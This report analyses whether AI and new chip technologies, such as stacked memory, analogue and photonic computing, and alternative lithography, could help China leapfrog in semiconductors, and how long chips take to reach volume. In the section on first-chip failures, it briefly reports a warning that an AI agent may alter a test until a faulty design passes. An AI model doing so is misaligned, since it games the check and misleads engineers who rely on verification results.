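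*AI and TCAD for Inverse Design and Defect Discovery* (2026) proposes training AI on simulated transistors to recognise defects, because experiments can't measure some of the physical quantities inside a device. Simulation gives the AI far more examples to learn from, but any mistakes in the simulation carry over into those examples. The AI may not recognise a new defect if the simulation leaves out its cause.

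AI has probably helped more with finding the causes of known problems. Lü said that AI agents could run the tests in a failure analysis and cut the work from hundreds of hours to less than 5.5. This would free skilled engineers, but the fab would still have to show that its fix works. If the analysis used to take 300 hours and a corrected wafer needs three months to pass through the fab, cutting the analysis to 5.5 hours would shorten the whole cycle by about an eighth.

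Neither claim includes a change in yield. Chip companies have good reasons to keep their yields secret, so AI may have raised them without outsiders knowing. The public evidence therefore isn't enough to determine how much AI helps in production, and the 30-fold figure doesn't mean that fabs are improving at anything like that rate.

### New materials and self-driving laboratories

The best-known attempt to find new materials with AI is GNoME, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. GNoME generated possible crystals, partly by swapping elements in known ones, and used a neural network to predict which would be stable. DeepMind then checked the promising ones with quantum-mechanical calculations and used the results to improve the network for the next round. It announced 2.2 million new crystals and considered about 380,000 of them stable enough to be good candidates for synthesis. They included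 about 52,000 layered compounds similar to graphene, which might be useful in electronics.

At the same time, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory presented the A-Lab, where robots mixed and heated powders, and AI chose the recipes and interpreted X-ray measurements of the products. It reportedly made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

Other chemists soon disputed both results. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. A group including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop concluded that the A-Lab had not made any new materials. The group considered the automatic X-ray analysis unreliable and thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the AI had predicted.

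DeepMind defended its work, pointing out that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Both replies have some merit, since GNoME did produce a large set of candidates and the A-Lab did run experiments with little human help. But besides being stable, a useful chip material has to form a uniform film, survive the heat and chemicals of later manufacturing steps, and not contaminate the rest of the chip.

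Later self-driving laboratories have worked on narrower problems, with clearer results. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, published in 2026, describes one that grew films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor suited to power electronics. Software adjusted the temperature, the power and two gas flows to make the crystal as orderly as possible. The researchers then extracted simple rules from the data and had a person follow them without the software.

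After 58 runs, the person had made a film with a disorder score of 183, against 182 for the software's best film (lower is better). Penkov and colleagues note that the person eventually reached 163, which beat the software. Rules like these may be more valuable than the film itself, because they put into writing some of an engineer's tacit knowledge, which is what a lagging fab most lacks.

AI has made less progress on photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes*, a review from July 2026, proposes a framework for a system that would adjust the material and the process together and correct slow changes during production, but does not present it as already working in a fab. A new photoresist would be very useful to China, which imports almost all of the photoresist it uses in immersion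 scanners. However, a good formula would not be enough on its own, because changing the chemical also changes how engineers have to coat the wafer.

### Beijing's AI4Chip plan

In August 2026 Beijing's E-Town development zone issued what it called China's first policy dedicated to using AI in the chip industry. The plan, known as AI4Chip, has the phrase "leapfrog development" (跨越式发展) in its full title. *北京亦庄发布全国首个AI4Chip专项政策* (孙, 2026) reports that it covers design, manufacturing, packaging, equipment and materials, and aims to make the industry less dependent on human experience and physical trial and error. By 2028 the zone wants three to five internationally influential companies in this field and at least ten applications that others can adopt. It plans to support them with city and district funds, any national money it can obtain, and vouchers for compute and AI models.

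AI4Chip is a local plan, but the zone is an important place to try it. *北京经开区发布首个人工智能赋能集成电路专项政策* (Beijing Daily, 2026) reports more than 400 chip-related companies there, led by SMIC, the toolmaker Naura and a memory maker from the CXMT group. The plan includes shared industry datasets and support for new ways of sharing data. If a fab and its toolmaker combined their records, AI would have much more data to learn from than either company has alone. Persuading companies to reveal their failures to one another will probably be harder than paying for the computers.

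No results were public by early December, which is unsurprising after little more than three months. Success will also be hard to judge because the published targets are for numbers of companies and applications, not working chips. Beijing has broader ambitions for AI in science, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2026–2028)* (2026) puts autonomous laboratories first among the city's priorities.

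AI4Chip is more likely to improve processes that these companies already run than to find new ones. In all the successful experiments, people had chosen the process and knew what result they wanted, such as a certain hole shape, layer thickness or edge position, so AI had a number to improve. Better versions of these tools could help SMIC get more working chips from its DUV scanners. But Lam and Applied Materials are developing similar tools and have far more experience with the most advanced fabs. To leapfrog, China would need AI to find a process that those companies do not already know how to improve.

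## Could a new kind of chip avoid the need for advanced lithography?

Some new kinds of chip need much less advanced lithography than Nvidia's, and a Shanghai company says it has one ready for mass production. Its chip stacks ordinary memory on a 14-nanometre processor and does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Chips that compute with light or analogue currents could bring far larger gains, but researchers have mostly shown those gains on one part of a computer or one kind of task.

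### Wei Shaojun's case for disruptive designs

Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, argues that China should stop following Nvidia's path. In a November 2025 speech, published in English in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*, he said that China had about a seventh of America's computing power and could not freely use manufacturing processes of 5 nanometres or below. He said it also depended heavily on Nvidia, because AI models, chip designs and software had all been developed around the company's products. If a Chinese firm copies those products with worse manufacturing equipment, it stays behind and still needs software that Nvidia controls.

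Wei's alternative is to move less data. AI chips spend much of their time and energy fetching numbers from memory, so an older processor could do more work if its memory sat directly on top of it. He would combine this with "software-defined" circuits, which the chip reconnects for each workload so that fewer of them sit idle. With 14-nanometre processors and 18-nanometre memory, both from Chinese factories, he expects performance comparable to Nvidia's 4-nanometre chips. He also said a very large computing centre built this way would use 85 percent less energy than a conventional one and cost 57 percent as much.

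The Tom's Hardware article *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* called the design strictly hypothetical and its efficiency unimpressive. Wei's figures of 120 trillion operations per second and 60 watts work out to 2 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 8.3 trillion for Nvidia's B200. But the B200's figure is for 4-bit numbers, and Wei did not say which format he meant. The B200 does only about a quarter as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so if Wei meant 16-bit, the two chips would be about equally efficient.

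Wei also has a commercial interest in the idea. He founded Dongfang Suanxin, a start-up that makes such chips, and is its chairman and chief executive. Investors, including a state AI fund, valued it at 12.3 billion yuan (about $1.8 billion) in April 2026.

### Stacking memory on the processor

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor, while Wei's design stacks memory on top of it and joins the two by hybrid bonding. If the copper pads are 5 micrometres apart, 40,000 connections fit in a square millimetre. Semiconductor Digest reproduced a Chinese engineer's comparison in which a processor waits 40 to 80 clock cycles for data from bonded memory and 150 to 300 for data from HBM.

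Chinese companies have worked on this for years. In 2022 Alibaba's research academy and Tsinghua Unigroup stacked 25-nanometre memory on a 55-nanometre processor. The stacked chip ran part of a recommendation system nine times as fast as an ordinary processor and was more than 300 times as energy-efficient.

Dongfang Suanxin launched a much more ambitious chip, the DF1000, in Shanghai on 13 July 2026. The company told Chen (*Nvidia's future challenger?*, 2026) that it was ready for mass production and that shipments would begin by the end of the year. TrendForce's *China's Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026) gives the chip's speed as 520 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 53 percent of the Nvidia H100's. Its memory bandwidth of 6.4 terabytes per second is a third higher than the H200's.

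On paper, this is a very good result for a 14-nanometre chip. Relative to the H100, the DF1000 does about as much arithmetic as Huawei's new Ascend 950DT, which uses a denser process, and it has 60 percent more memory bandwidth. It also needs no HBM, which Epoch AI considers the near-term limit on Huawei's production. A 14-nanometre process takes fewer repeated exposures than a 7-nanometre one, so a fab can process more wafers with the same scanners.

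In August, another Chinese company, Guangyu Xinchen, said it was already mass-producing a stacked chip for edge devices, which run AI outside data centres (Hsiao, 2026, DIGITIMES). These chips are smaller, but they give Chinese factories practice with bonding.

Stacking often lowers yields, as Wei acknowledged. If a stack has one processor layer and four memory layers, and 90 percent of each kind of layer work, only about 59 percent of the stacks will work (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59), unless the factory can find the bad layers before bonding them. The memory also has to fit above the processor, so a large capacity takes many layers, and each one makes it harder for heat to escape. Wei called limited access to advanced processes the Chinese industry's fundamental constraint and the ultimate ceiling on its performance.

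The company plans two successors to the DF1000. TrendForce reports that the first, the DF2000, should double the DF1000's performance and launch in the last quarter of 2026. But Wei told China Daily's *New AI chip to boost computing hardware* (2026) only that the next generation would tape out by the end of the year, which would put volume production well into 2027. The second, the DF3000, is due in late 2027 and should double performance again. It would do about 2.1 times as much arithmetic as the H100, a little less than Nvidia's B300 from 2025.

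Nvidia could also adopt the idea. AMD already bonds extra memory to its processors, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in remarks posted on SemiWiki that TSMC had worked on stacking for nearly a decade. If Nvidia put the same memory on a 3-nanometre processor, it would regain much of its lead. Stacking would still help China more at first, because Nvidia can buy HBM and Chinese companies mostly cannot.

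Production volume remains the larger problem. Epoch AI's forecasts imply that Nvidia will produce about 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. To match that, China would need 190 million DF1000s or almost 50 million DF3000s. Even the smaller number is more than thirty times the number of AI chips that Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

### Computing inside the memory

Analogue computing in memory goes further and does arithmetic in the memory cells themselves. Each cell stores a number as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The chip applies a voltage to each row, and each cell passes a current equal to its row's voltage times its own conductance. The currents in each column add up. With voltages of 2 and 1 and conductances of 3 and 4, a column carries 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 units of current. An array with thousands of cells does all its multiplications at once, without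 moving the stored numbers.

*Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) cites projections that analog compute-in-memory chips could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's A100 chip from 2020, for models that fit on them. The memory cells do not need fine lithography, since researchers have built good ones on a 40-nanometre process.

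The main difficulty is accuracy, because conductances are slightly wrong when the chip stores them and drift afterwards. In a simulation by Karfakis and Gupta, Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, scored 74.4 percent on a set of benchmarks with ordinary arithmetic but only 27.0 percent on analogue arrays a day after programming. They raised the analogue score to 72.2 percent without retraining the model, by subtracting the part of each input that stays the same and then mixing the remaining numbers so that a few large ones no longer dominate. Digital circuits reverse the mixing afterwards, so a perfect array would give exactly the same answer with or without the method.

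This is a large improvement, but nobody has built the simulated chip. At one cell per parameter, Phi-4 would fill roughly 14,000 arrays of a million cells each. Digital circuits would still have to handle attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, because its numbers change with every input. Converters between analogue and digital signals account for up to 60 percent of the energy and almost 80 percent of the area in such chips, according to *Efficient In-Memory Acceleration of Sparse Block Diagonal LLMs* (2025).

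The best-known Chinese result comes from *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used analogue arrays to solve matrix equations of the form Ax = b for the unknown x. One circuit gives an answer accurate to only two or three bits. A second chip calculates the remaining error, and the first circuit then solves for a correction. Each round adds about three bits, and after ten rounds the team had inverted a 16 × 16 matrix to 24-bit precision. That is excellent for analogue hardware made on a 40-nanometre process.

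Peking University said that, with future improvements, the chip could be 1,000 times as fast as top digital processors such as the H100. But Zuo and colleagues compared their circuit with only one of the H100's 16,896 cores, because a graphics processor's speed rises in proportion to its number of cores. A circuit 1,000 times as fast as one core would therefore match about 6 percent of the chip. They have built their equation-solving circuit only with 8 × 8 arrays. From the speeds they measured, they project that it would be about ten times as fast as one core for 128 × 128 matrices. The thousandfold figure assumes larger arrays and faster circuits than they built. The circuit also solves matrix equations, whereas most AI work consists of multiplying matrices.

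### What is a thousandfold speed-up worth?

Even a true thousandfold gain may do little for the whole computer. Suppose a part takes 60 percent of a workload's time and becomes 1,000 times faster, while the other 40 percent stays the same. The new time, as a share of the old, is

**0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4006,**

so the whole workload runs 1 ÷ 0.4006 ≈ 2.5 times as fast. An infinitely fast part would do no better than 2.5.

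If the part became only 10 times faster, the workload would run 2.2 times as fast. Speeding up the rest would then help more than speeding up that part further. Halving the time spent on the other 40 percent would raise the overall speed-up to 3.8. This is a good reason to prefer stacked memory, which reduces the time spent waiting for data, to a device that only makes the arithmetic faster.

### Computing with light

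A photonic chip encodes numbers in beams of light, sends the beams through components that weaken each one by a set amount, and adds up the light that comes out. Many wavelengths can share one channel, so a few components can do many multiplications at once. The components have to be large by chip standards because light does not fit through much smaller ones. Older factories can therefore make them, which is an advantage for a country without EUV.

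Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* describes the most complete processor of this kind. It runs standard image and language models with nearly the accuracy of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and does 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts, or about 0.8 trillion per watt. The H100 does about 1.4 trillion per watt at its rated 700 watts, although the number formats differ a little. Light does the multiplication in Lightmatter's processor, but the package also needs 50 billion transistors to control its million photonic components, compared with 80 billion transistors in the whole H100.

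Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, use the term "system tax" for the overhead of an optical chip's supporting parts, which include lasers, memory and converters between light and digital signals. In their model, the power a converter needs doubles with each extra bit of precision, so converting 8-bit results takes 16 times as much power as converting 4-bit ones. They say it is unclear when optical computing gives a lasting advantage in a complete system. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis which found that optics save energy mainly with large models and many simultaneous requests, when each conversion serves more multiplications.

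Photonic chips do best on certain kinds of task. Dumé (2025) reports in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* that the Singapore company Lightelligence solved one kind of optimisation problem in five nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best systems based on graphics processors. *All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents LightGen, a Chinese chip that generates images with millions of optical "neurons". Notebookcheck's *Light-based chip claims 100× faster, more efficient performance than Nvidia A100* compares LightGen with a chip that was already five years old.

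The British company Lumai seems closest to selling an optical computer for large language models. In April 2026 it offered a server for evaluation that ran models with billions of parameters, and claimed energy savings of up to 90 percent (announced in Electronics360's *Optical computing system runs billion-parameter LLMs in real time*, 2026). Customers' tests will be better evidence of the savings than Lumai's own figure.

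Lightmatter has shifted its focus to using light to connect chips, because moving data limits AI systems even when the arithmetic requires almost no resources. Better connections would help China, since Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them, but American companies can buy the same technology.

### Transistors without silicon

Two-dimensional materials are sheets only a few atoms thick, and carbon nanotubes are rolled-up sheets of carbon about a nanometre wide. In a silicon transistor, if the channel that carries current is very short, current leaks through even when the transistor is off. A channel made from one of these thinner materials is easier to switch off, so the transistor could be smaller or use less power.

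In 2019 a team at MIT built a working 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 carbon nanotube transistors. In 2025 researchers at Fudan University made a 32-bit processor from 5,900 transistors of molybdenum disulphide, a two-dimensional material. The Fudan chip ran at kilohertz speeds, about a million times slower than ordinary processors. An H100 has more than 13 million times as many transistors. To close that gap, factories would have to cover entire wafers with nearly perfect material and attach billions of reliable electrical contacts.

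The gain might also be modest. Lightmatter, a competitor, argues that nanotubes could at most double the efficiency of computation, because the wires between transistors use about half of the energy. These transistors still need lithography, because a fab has to print their contacts and wires, and the density of those patterns limits the density of the chip. China could use coarse patterns and stack several layers of transistors, but TSMC, Intel and Samsung also work on two-dimensional materials, according to SemiAnalysis, and could combine them with EUV.

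### Other ways to print fine patterns

China could also keep the conventional chip and replace the lithography machine. Tsinghua University has proposed making EUV light with a particle accelerator. Electrons circle a ring in bunches so short that they emit light in step, which makes the light much brighter. In 2021 a Chinese and German team tested the principle at a ring in Berlin, where the bunches kept their shape for one full turn. The laser that formed them had a wavelength of 1,064 nanometres, almost 80 times that of EUV light.

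The researchers hope for at least a kilowatt of EUV light, four times the 250 watts a production machine needs. CoinGeek relayed a 2023 report that they were discussing sites in Xiongan, near Beijing, for a factory with several lithography machines around one accelerator. A fault in the accelerator could stop all of them. Controlling the electrons was also still a problem. A strong light source would solve one of the hardest problems in building an EUV machine, but China would also need the mirrors, the precise stages that move the wafer, and suitable masks and chemicals.

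X-ray lithography uses even shorter wavelengths, around a nanometre. Ordinary lenses cannot focus X-rays, so the traditional method holds a full-size mask just above the wafer. An ordinary scanner shrinks the mask's pattern along with any errors in it, but this method copies the errors at full size. IBM worked on the technique for years in the 1980s and 1990s before the industry chose other methods. Substrate, an American start-up, revived it in October 2025 with an accelerator-based machine and showed features about 12 nanometres wide. If Substrate succeeds, the country that already leads in chip design may benefit first.

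Nanoimprint needs no fine optics. A machine presses a patterned stamp into liquid resin, hardens the resin with ultraviolet light and lifts the stamp off. Canon launched a version in 2023 that prints lines 14 nanometres wide, which it considers sufficient for a 5-nanometre process. The Chinese company Prinano said in August 2025 that it had delivered a machine for lines under 10 nanometres. But a speck of dust can damage the stamp, which then repeats the defect on every chip it prints. Aligning dozens of stamped layers is also difficult. Memory makers can tolerate more defects because they build in spare cells, so nanoimprint may help China with memory before processors.

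These candidates avoid different amounts of the advanced fab:

| Candidate | What older factories could make | What would still benefit from an advanced fab |
|---|---|---|
| Memory stacked on logic | The whole chip, at 14 nanometres | Arithmetic per chip and per watt |
| Analogue computing in memory | The memory arrays, at 40 nanometres | The digital circuits for attention |
| Photonic chips | The optical components | Control electronics and memory |
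| Two-dimensional materials and nanotubes | Small, coarse circuits | Dense contacts and wiring |
| Accelerator EUV, X-rays and nanoimprint | Nothing new by themselves | Everything except the printing step |

Stacking, analogue computing and photonics therefore ease the lithography limit, while the new printing methods are meant to overcome it. If one of those methods worked, China could also use it to make ordinary chips, keeping most existing designs and software. But China would still have to master the other steps of an advanced process and achieve a good yield.

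### Where would AI help most?

AI could probably help soonest by writing software for stacked chips. Wei considers Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, a key risk for any alternative because customers have written so much software for it. His software-defined circuits also need good instructions for arranging each workload. An AI system can write such programs, run them and measure their speed within minutes. OpenAI's models have already done similar work for the company's Jalapeño chip, and a new architecture leaves more room for improvement because people have spent less time optimising software for it.

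Photonic design is also promising. In inverse design, engineers specify what a component should do with light, and a computer searches for a shape that does it. Laser Focus World's *Photons power AI chip, calculations at speed of light* describes a small AI accelerator designed this way, whose shape performs the calculation. *Toward Large-Scale Photonics-Empowered AI Systems* (2026) argues that manual design is inadequate for large photonic systems. Zhu and colleagues want automated tools to design the optics and electronics together, which could reduce the system tax as well as improve the optics. AI could also use quick feedback from simulations to search for better ways to fit models to the imperfect arrays in analogue chips.

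AI would help less with nanotubes or a new lithography machine, because progress on both depends on slow physical experiments. Unfortunately for China, these are the options that could do most to raise the ceiling Wei described.

There is no clear public example of AI getting any of these technologies to market sooner. The DF1000 came only about two years after Dongfang Suanxin was founded in May 2024, but China Daily traces its technology to more than two decades of research.

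## How long does a discovery take to become chips in volume?

A better design for an existing manufacturing process can reach volume production in two or three years. A discovery that needs a new fab takes about three to five years, and a new lithography method can take decades. These delays are the main reason to think AI-driven leapfrogging is unlikely. Even if AI found a breakthrough in an afternoon, engineers would still have to check it, build it and learn to make it reliably, which would give the leading country time to respond.

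### The steps in order

The table lists the main delays. Its figures for wafers, packaging and yield come from Yinug, in *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, which the US Semiconductor Industry Association published in 2021. The newest processes may take longer, because they have more layers. The fab times are from TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026). The figure for verification comes from Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), and the one for optics from Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*

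| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Verifying the design | About half of the design project |
| Processing the wafers | 12 weeks on average, 14 to 20 for advanced processes |
| Packaging and testing | Up to 6 weeks |
| Raising the yield of a new process | About 24 weeks |
| Building a fab | 2 to 3 years |
| Bringing a new fab to mass production | 1 to 2 more years |
| Making the optics for one of ASML's newest EUV machines | 1 year |

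Some of these steps overlap, so the total time is less than the sum of their times. A chip company can order its fab before it has finished developing the process that will run there, if it is willing to risk the money.

### Most first chips fail

AI can do much of the checking before tape-out, but Wang warns that an agent may "repair" a test until a faulty design passes it. Agents trained on the same data may also miss the same error. Other errors appear only when the parts of a chip work together. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a finished product can fail in use even if every block passed its tests and the software started up on an emulated chip.

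In Siemens EDA's survey, the share of chip projects that work the first time, known as first-silicon success, fell from 14.4 percent in 2024 to the 5 percent that Piotech's chairman cited for 2026. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* puts the historical rate at around 30 percent. The survey's recruitment method changed in 2024, so the fall since then is better evidence than the longer decline. Many participants work on AI accelerators and other complicated processors, which makes the result more relevant to AI chips but perhaps less typical of the industry.

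AI has not reversed the fall in first-silicon success so far, and Siemens EDA does not attribute the fall to any single cause. In its *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8 percent of participants said they used AI for verification beyond trials, but only 9 percent had integrated it broadly.

After a failure, engineers do a respin, which means correcting the design, ordering new masks and waiting for new wafers. On an advanced process the wafers alone take 14 to 20 weeks, so two respins can take most of a year. A mistake in the upper layers of wiring takes less time to fix if the fab has set aside some partly finished wafers.

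### Why a wafer takes months

The trade association ECIA estimates that a fab needs 1 to 1.5 days for each mask layer. A 28-nanometre chip has 40 to 50 layers and a 7-nanometre chip has 80 to 85, so the 7-nanometre chip spends roughly 80 to 128 days in the fab. SMIC's repeated DUV exposures require extra masks, so working around EUV lengthens production as well as lowering yield.

This also limits how fast a fab's engineers can learn. If a wafer takes 16 weeks to process, engineers who change an early step see the effect on finished chips about three times a year. They can try many variations at once and measure wafers partway through, but each new round of full trials has to wait for the results of the last one. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than the engineers would still get about three rounds a year.

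Manufacturers then have to qualify working chips, which means showing that they will last. In a standard test, they run a sample of chips hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to expose early wear. A simulation may predict the result, but a customer about to put 100,000 chips in a data centre will probably want the real test.

Moving production is also slow. The World Economic Forum's *When the chips are down* (2022) says that shifting a chip to another site usually adds six months, even if the site already exists. Changing manufacturers typically adds a year or more, because engineers have to adapt the design to a different process.

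### Building the fab

Wei gave his figures when asked about Elon Musk's plan to build his own fabs, and said there was no shortcut. He has an interest in discouraging competitors, but other estimates are similar. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world* cites a CSET study of about 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. On average, those fabs took 682 days from the start of construction to production.

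Mass production can take more than a year to begin after a fab's building is finished. TrendForce reports that TSMC should complete the first building of its 1.4-nanometre fab by April 2027 and could start pilot production that summer. Mass production should follow in the second half of 2028, even though TSMC has more practice at this than anyone.

A new chip design for an existing process avoids this wait, and a new process can avoid some of the wait if a fab can install it on existing lines. TSMC, for example, is converting some of its 5-nanometre capacity to 3 nanometres.

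### What faster design does to the whole project

Wang offers a simple model of how much time AI could save. Each stage of a chip project takes some share of the original time, and AI speeds it up by some factor:

**new time ÷ old time = sum of (each stage's share ÷ its speed-up) + overhead**

The overhead is the extra time needed to manage the AI's work and keep proper evidence that the design is correct. Wang assumed all of the inputs to illustrate the method, and he does not present the results as a forecast. The table shows his central scenario for a custom chip, set at some point between about 2027 and 2031.

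| Stage | Share of old time | Assumed speed-up | Time left, as share of old total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and circuit code | 15% | 4 | 3.8% |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 2 | 17.5% |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.25 | 16.0% |
| Fabrication, assembly and production testing | 20% | 1.03 | 19.4% |
| Testing and qualifying the finished chip | 10% | 1.2 | 8.3% |
| Overhead | – | – | 3.0% |
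| **Total** | **100%** | | **68.0%** |

The project takes 68 percent as long as before, so it is about 1.5 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.47), even though design became four times as fast and verification twice as fast. A three-year project would take just over two years.

If AI did the first two stages instantly, the remaining stages and the overhead would still take about 47 percent of the old time, for a speed-up of 2.1 times. The three-year project would take 17 months, and a better AI designer could not shorten it further. Vendors advertise speed-ups of up to 50 times, but these are for single tasks.

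The table treats the project as a single pass from specification to qualified chip. Wang thinks avoiding respins could matter more than speeding up any one stage. In the three-year example, faster design and verification together save about ten months, and preventing one respin might save another five or six. Letting AI spend longer on verification could therefore make sense if it catches a mistake that would otherwise reach the fab.

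The model also stops before volume production. Suppose the new chip needs a fab that takes three years to build and start up, and the company waits for a working chip before it begins building. The total then falls from six years to five, a speed-up of only 1.2 times. Building the fab while developing the chip would save more time, but the company would have to commit billions of dollars before knowing whether the technology worked.

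### How EUV took 33 years

EUV is the best-documented example of a discovery that needed a new kind of machine. Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented the first EUV images in 1986. The first phones with chips made by EUV went on sale in 2019.

At first, few people believed in extreme ultraviolet lithography. VerWey (2024) recounts in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* that Kinoshita's audience seemed unwilling to accept that anyone had made an image by bending X-rays. In the same year, Bell Laboratories proposed similar work to the US government and received an "extremely negative" review. The reviewers thought silicon chips would never need features as small as 100 nanometres.

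Intel approved $200 million for EUV in 1992. When government cuts threatened the American laboratories' research in 1996, Intel organised a partnership that invested more than $270 million over six years, according to Hacker's *How ASML took over the world*. ASML started its own programme in 1997. In 2001 it assigned a small team to build a prototype, and in 2006 it shipped the first prototypes to research centres in Belgium and New York. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by ASML, quotes the programme's leader, Jos Benschop, admitting that he had once expected volume production by 2006.

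It took 13 more years, largely because the light source was too weak. The source hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser and turns them into a plasma that emits EUV light. ASML needed 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour, and for years the source fell far short. Engineers at Cymer, ASML's American supplier, improved it by using two laser pulses, one to shape each droplet and another to vaporise it. ASML and TSMC later made the droplets about half as big without losing any light, so that less tin collected on the mirror.

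Better thinking could have saved some of this time. Early scepticism delayed the work by perhaps five years, and a good forecast of what chips would need might have prevented most of that delay. An accurate simulation of the plasma could also have suggested the second laser pulse and the smaller droplets sooner.

Other delays came from experiments. Engineers had to run the light source to find out how quickly tin built up on a real mirror. ASML and TSMC kept working until their machine could process 500 wafers a day for a month, and each such test takes a month. Chipmakers then needed one or two process generations to learn to use EUV well. They had to adapt their masks, photoresists and design software to the new machine, and a change to one affected the others.

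Progress also depended on suppliers and money. The mirrors had to come from Zeiss, the German optics company, which first had to learn to make them. By 2012 ASML was struggling to pay for the work, so it sold 23 percent of itself to Intel, TSMC and Samsung. The sale also helped it buy Cymer for $2.5 billion. By some estimates the industry had spent more than $20 billion on EUV by 2014, with no guarantee of a usable machine. A clever AI could have made a better case to investors, but the project would still have needed their money.

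Suppose, as a rough guess, that AI had halved the 20 years before the first EUV prototypes and cut the 13 years after them by a quarter. EUV would still have taken about 20 years.

China already knows that EUV works and which kind of light source succeeded, so its own EUV machine should not take 33 years. ASML's history is a better guide to a method that nobody has yet used in production, such as EUV from a particle accelerator. Even such a method may take less time than EUV did, because EUV required a new light source, new optics and a vacuum all at once. Some methods never reach production. The industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars on lithography with 157-nanometre light before Nikon gave up on it in 2005.

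### Know-how that nobody has written down

Much of what ASML and its customers learned in those years is tacit knowledge, which is hard for a competitor or an AI to pick up by reading. The best-known study of such knowledge is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), for which the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American bomb designers. The designers had equations, computer programs and decades of test results, yet they decided when to trust a program's answer about a new design using judgement they had learned from older colleagues and from nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if people stopped designing and testing the weapons, the skill could die out with the last designers, even if every document survived.

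They also noted that countries with good information about the first bomb did not build their own much faster. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a copy four years later. Tacit knowledge explains only part of that delay, because the Soviet Union also had to build a reactor and produce the plutonium.

Chipmaking offers similar evidence. Hacker reports that an ASML engineer once told the founder of SMEE, a Chinese lithography company, that SMEE could not reproduce ASML's machines even with the blueprints. Chinese companies have tried to hire former ASML engineers, and at least one former employee illegally passed on company information, but Hacker sees no sign that this narrowed the gap. An executive told Nikkei Asia that an SMEE scanner still did not work properly after a year in a customer's fab.

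Hiring a few people may achieve little because no one person knows the whole machine. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that the people who work on the light source mostly have no idea how the optics work. A competitor would need experts from dozens of fields, many of them employed by suppliers, to work together.

A lagging country can eventually acquire tacit knowledge. SMIC learned to make 7-nanometre chips, and Aishengna's first immersion scanners suggest that Chinese lithography is improving, despite the machines' remaining faults. AI might speed up this learning if it could study what machines and engineers do. Forethought notes that AI companies currently lack such data because chip specialists work elsewhere and pass their knowledge "from master to apprentice".

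Some Chinese companies are already collecting useful records. An engineer at the toolmaker Naura told Nikkei Asia that chipmakers share data and settings from their foreign machines to help local suppliers tune their own machines. An AI could learn a lot from such records, even if they are incomplete.

### Could AI shorten the delays themselves?

Every estimate so far assumes that the physical steps will take about as long as they do now. In Forethought's "rapid scenario", however, AI first improves its own software by a factor of a million or more within months, while the chips stay the same. That makes it capable enough to greatly shorten the delays in developing and producing chips, so hardware progress is fast from the start. Forethought finds this fairly plausible, along with two slower scenarios. In one, the software gains run out after a factor of about a thousand, and hardware then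 improves slowly at first.

Such an AI would have a lot of delay to cut, because wafers spend most of their time in the fab waiting, as an article on EmbeddedRelated explains. Suppose a wafer waits for 10 of its 16 weeks. If better planning halved the wait, the wafer would take 11 weeks, and the fab would get almost five rounds of trials a year instead of three. Piotech already uses virtual copies of its machines to plan how wafers move and to predict breakdowns, according to Yicai.

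Much of the waiting occurs because fabs try to keep expensive machines busy, which creates queues. A fab can let test wafers jump the queue, but this delays the other wafers. SMIC already has too few scanners, so keeping some idle to shorten the queues would further limit its output.

Fabs could also be built faster. The engineering company Exyte says a fab takes about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Exyte attributes the difference to slow permits and to American crews not working around the clock. An American fab could therefore take half as long without any new technology. Robots that installed pipes and machines day and night might save more time, but they would have to be built first.

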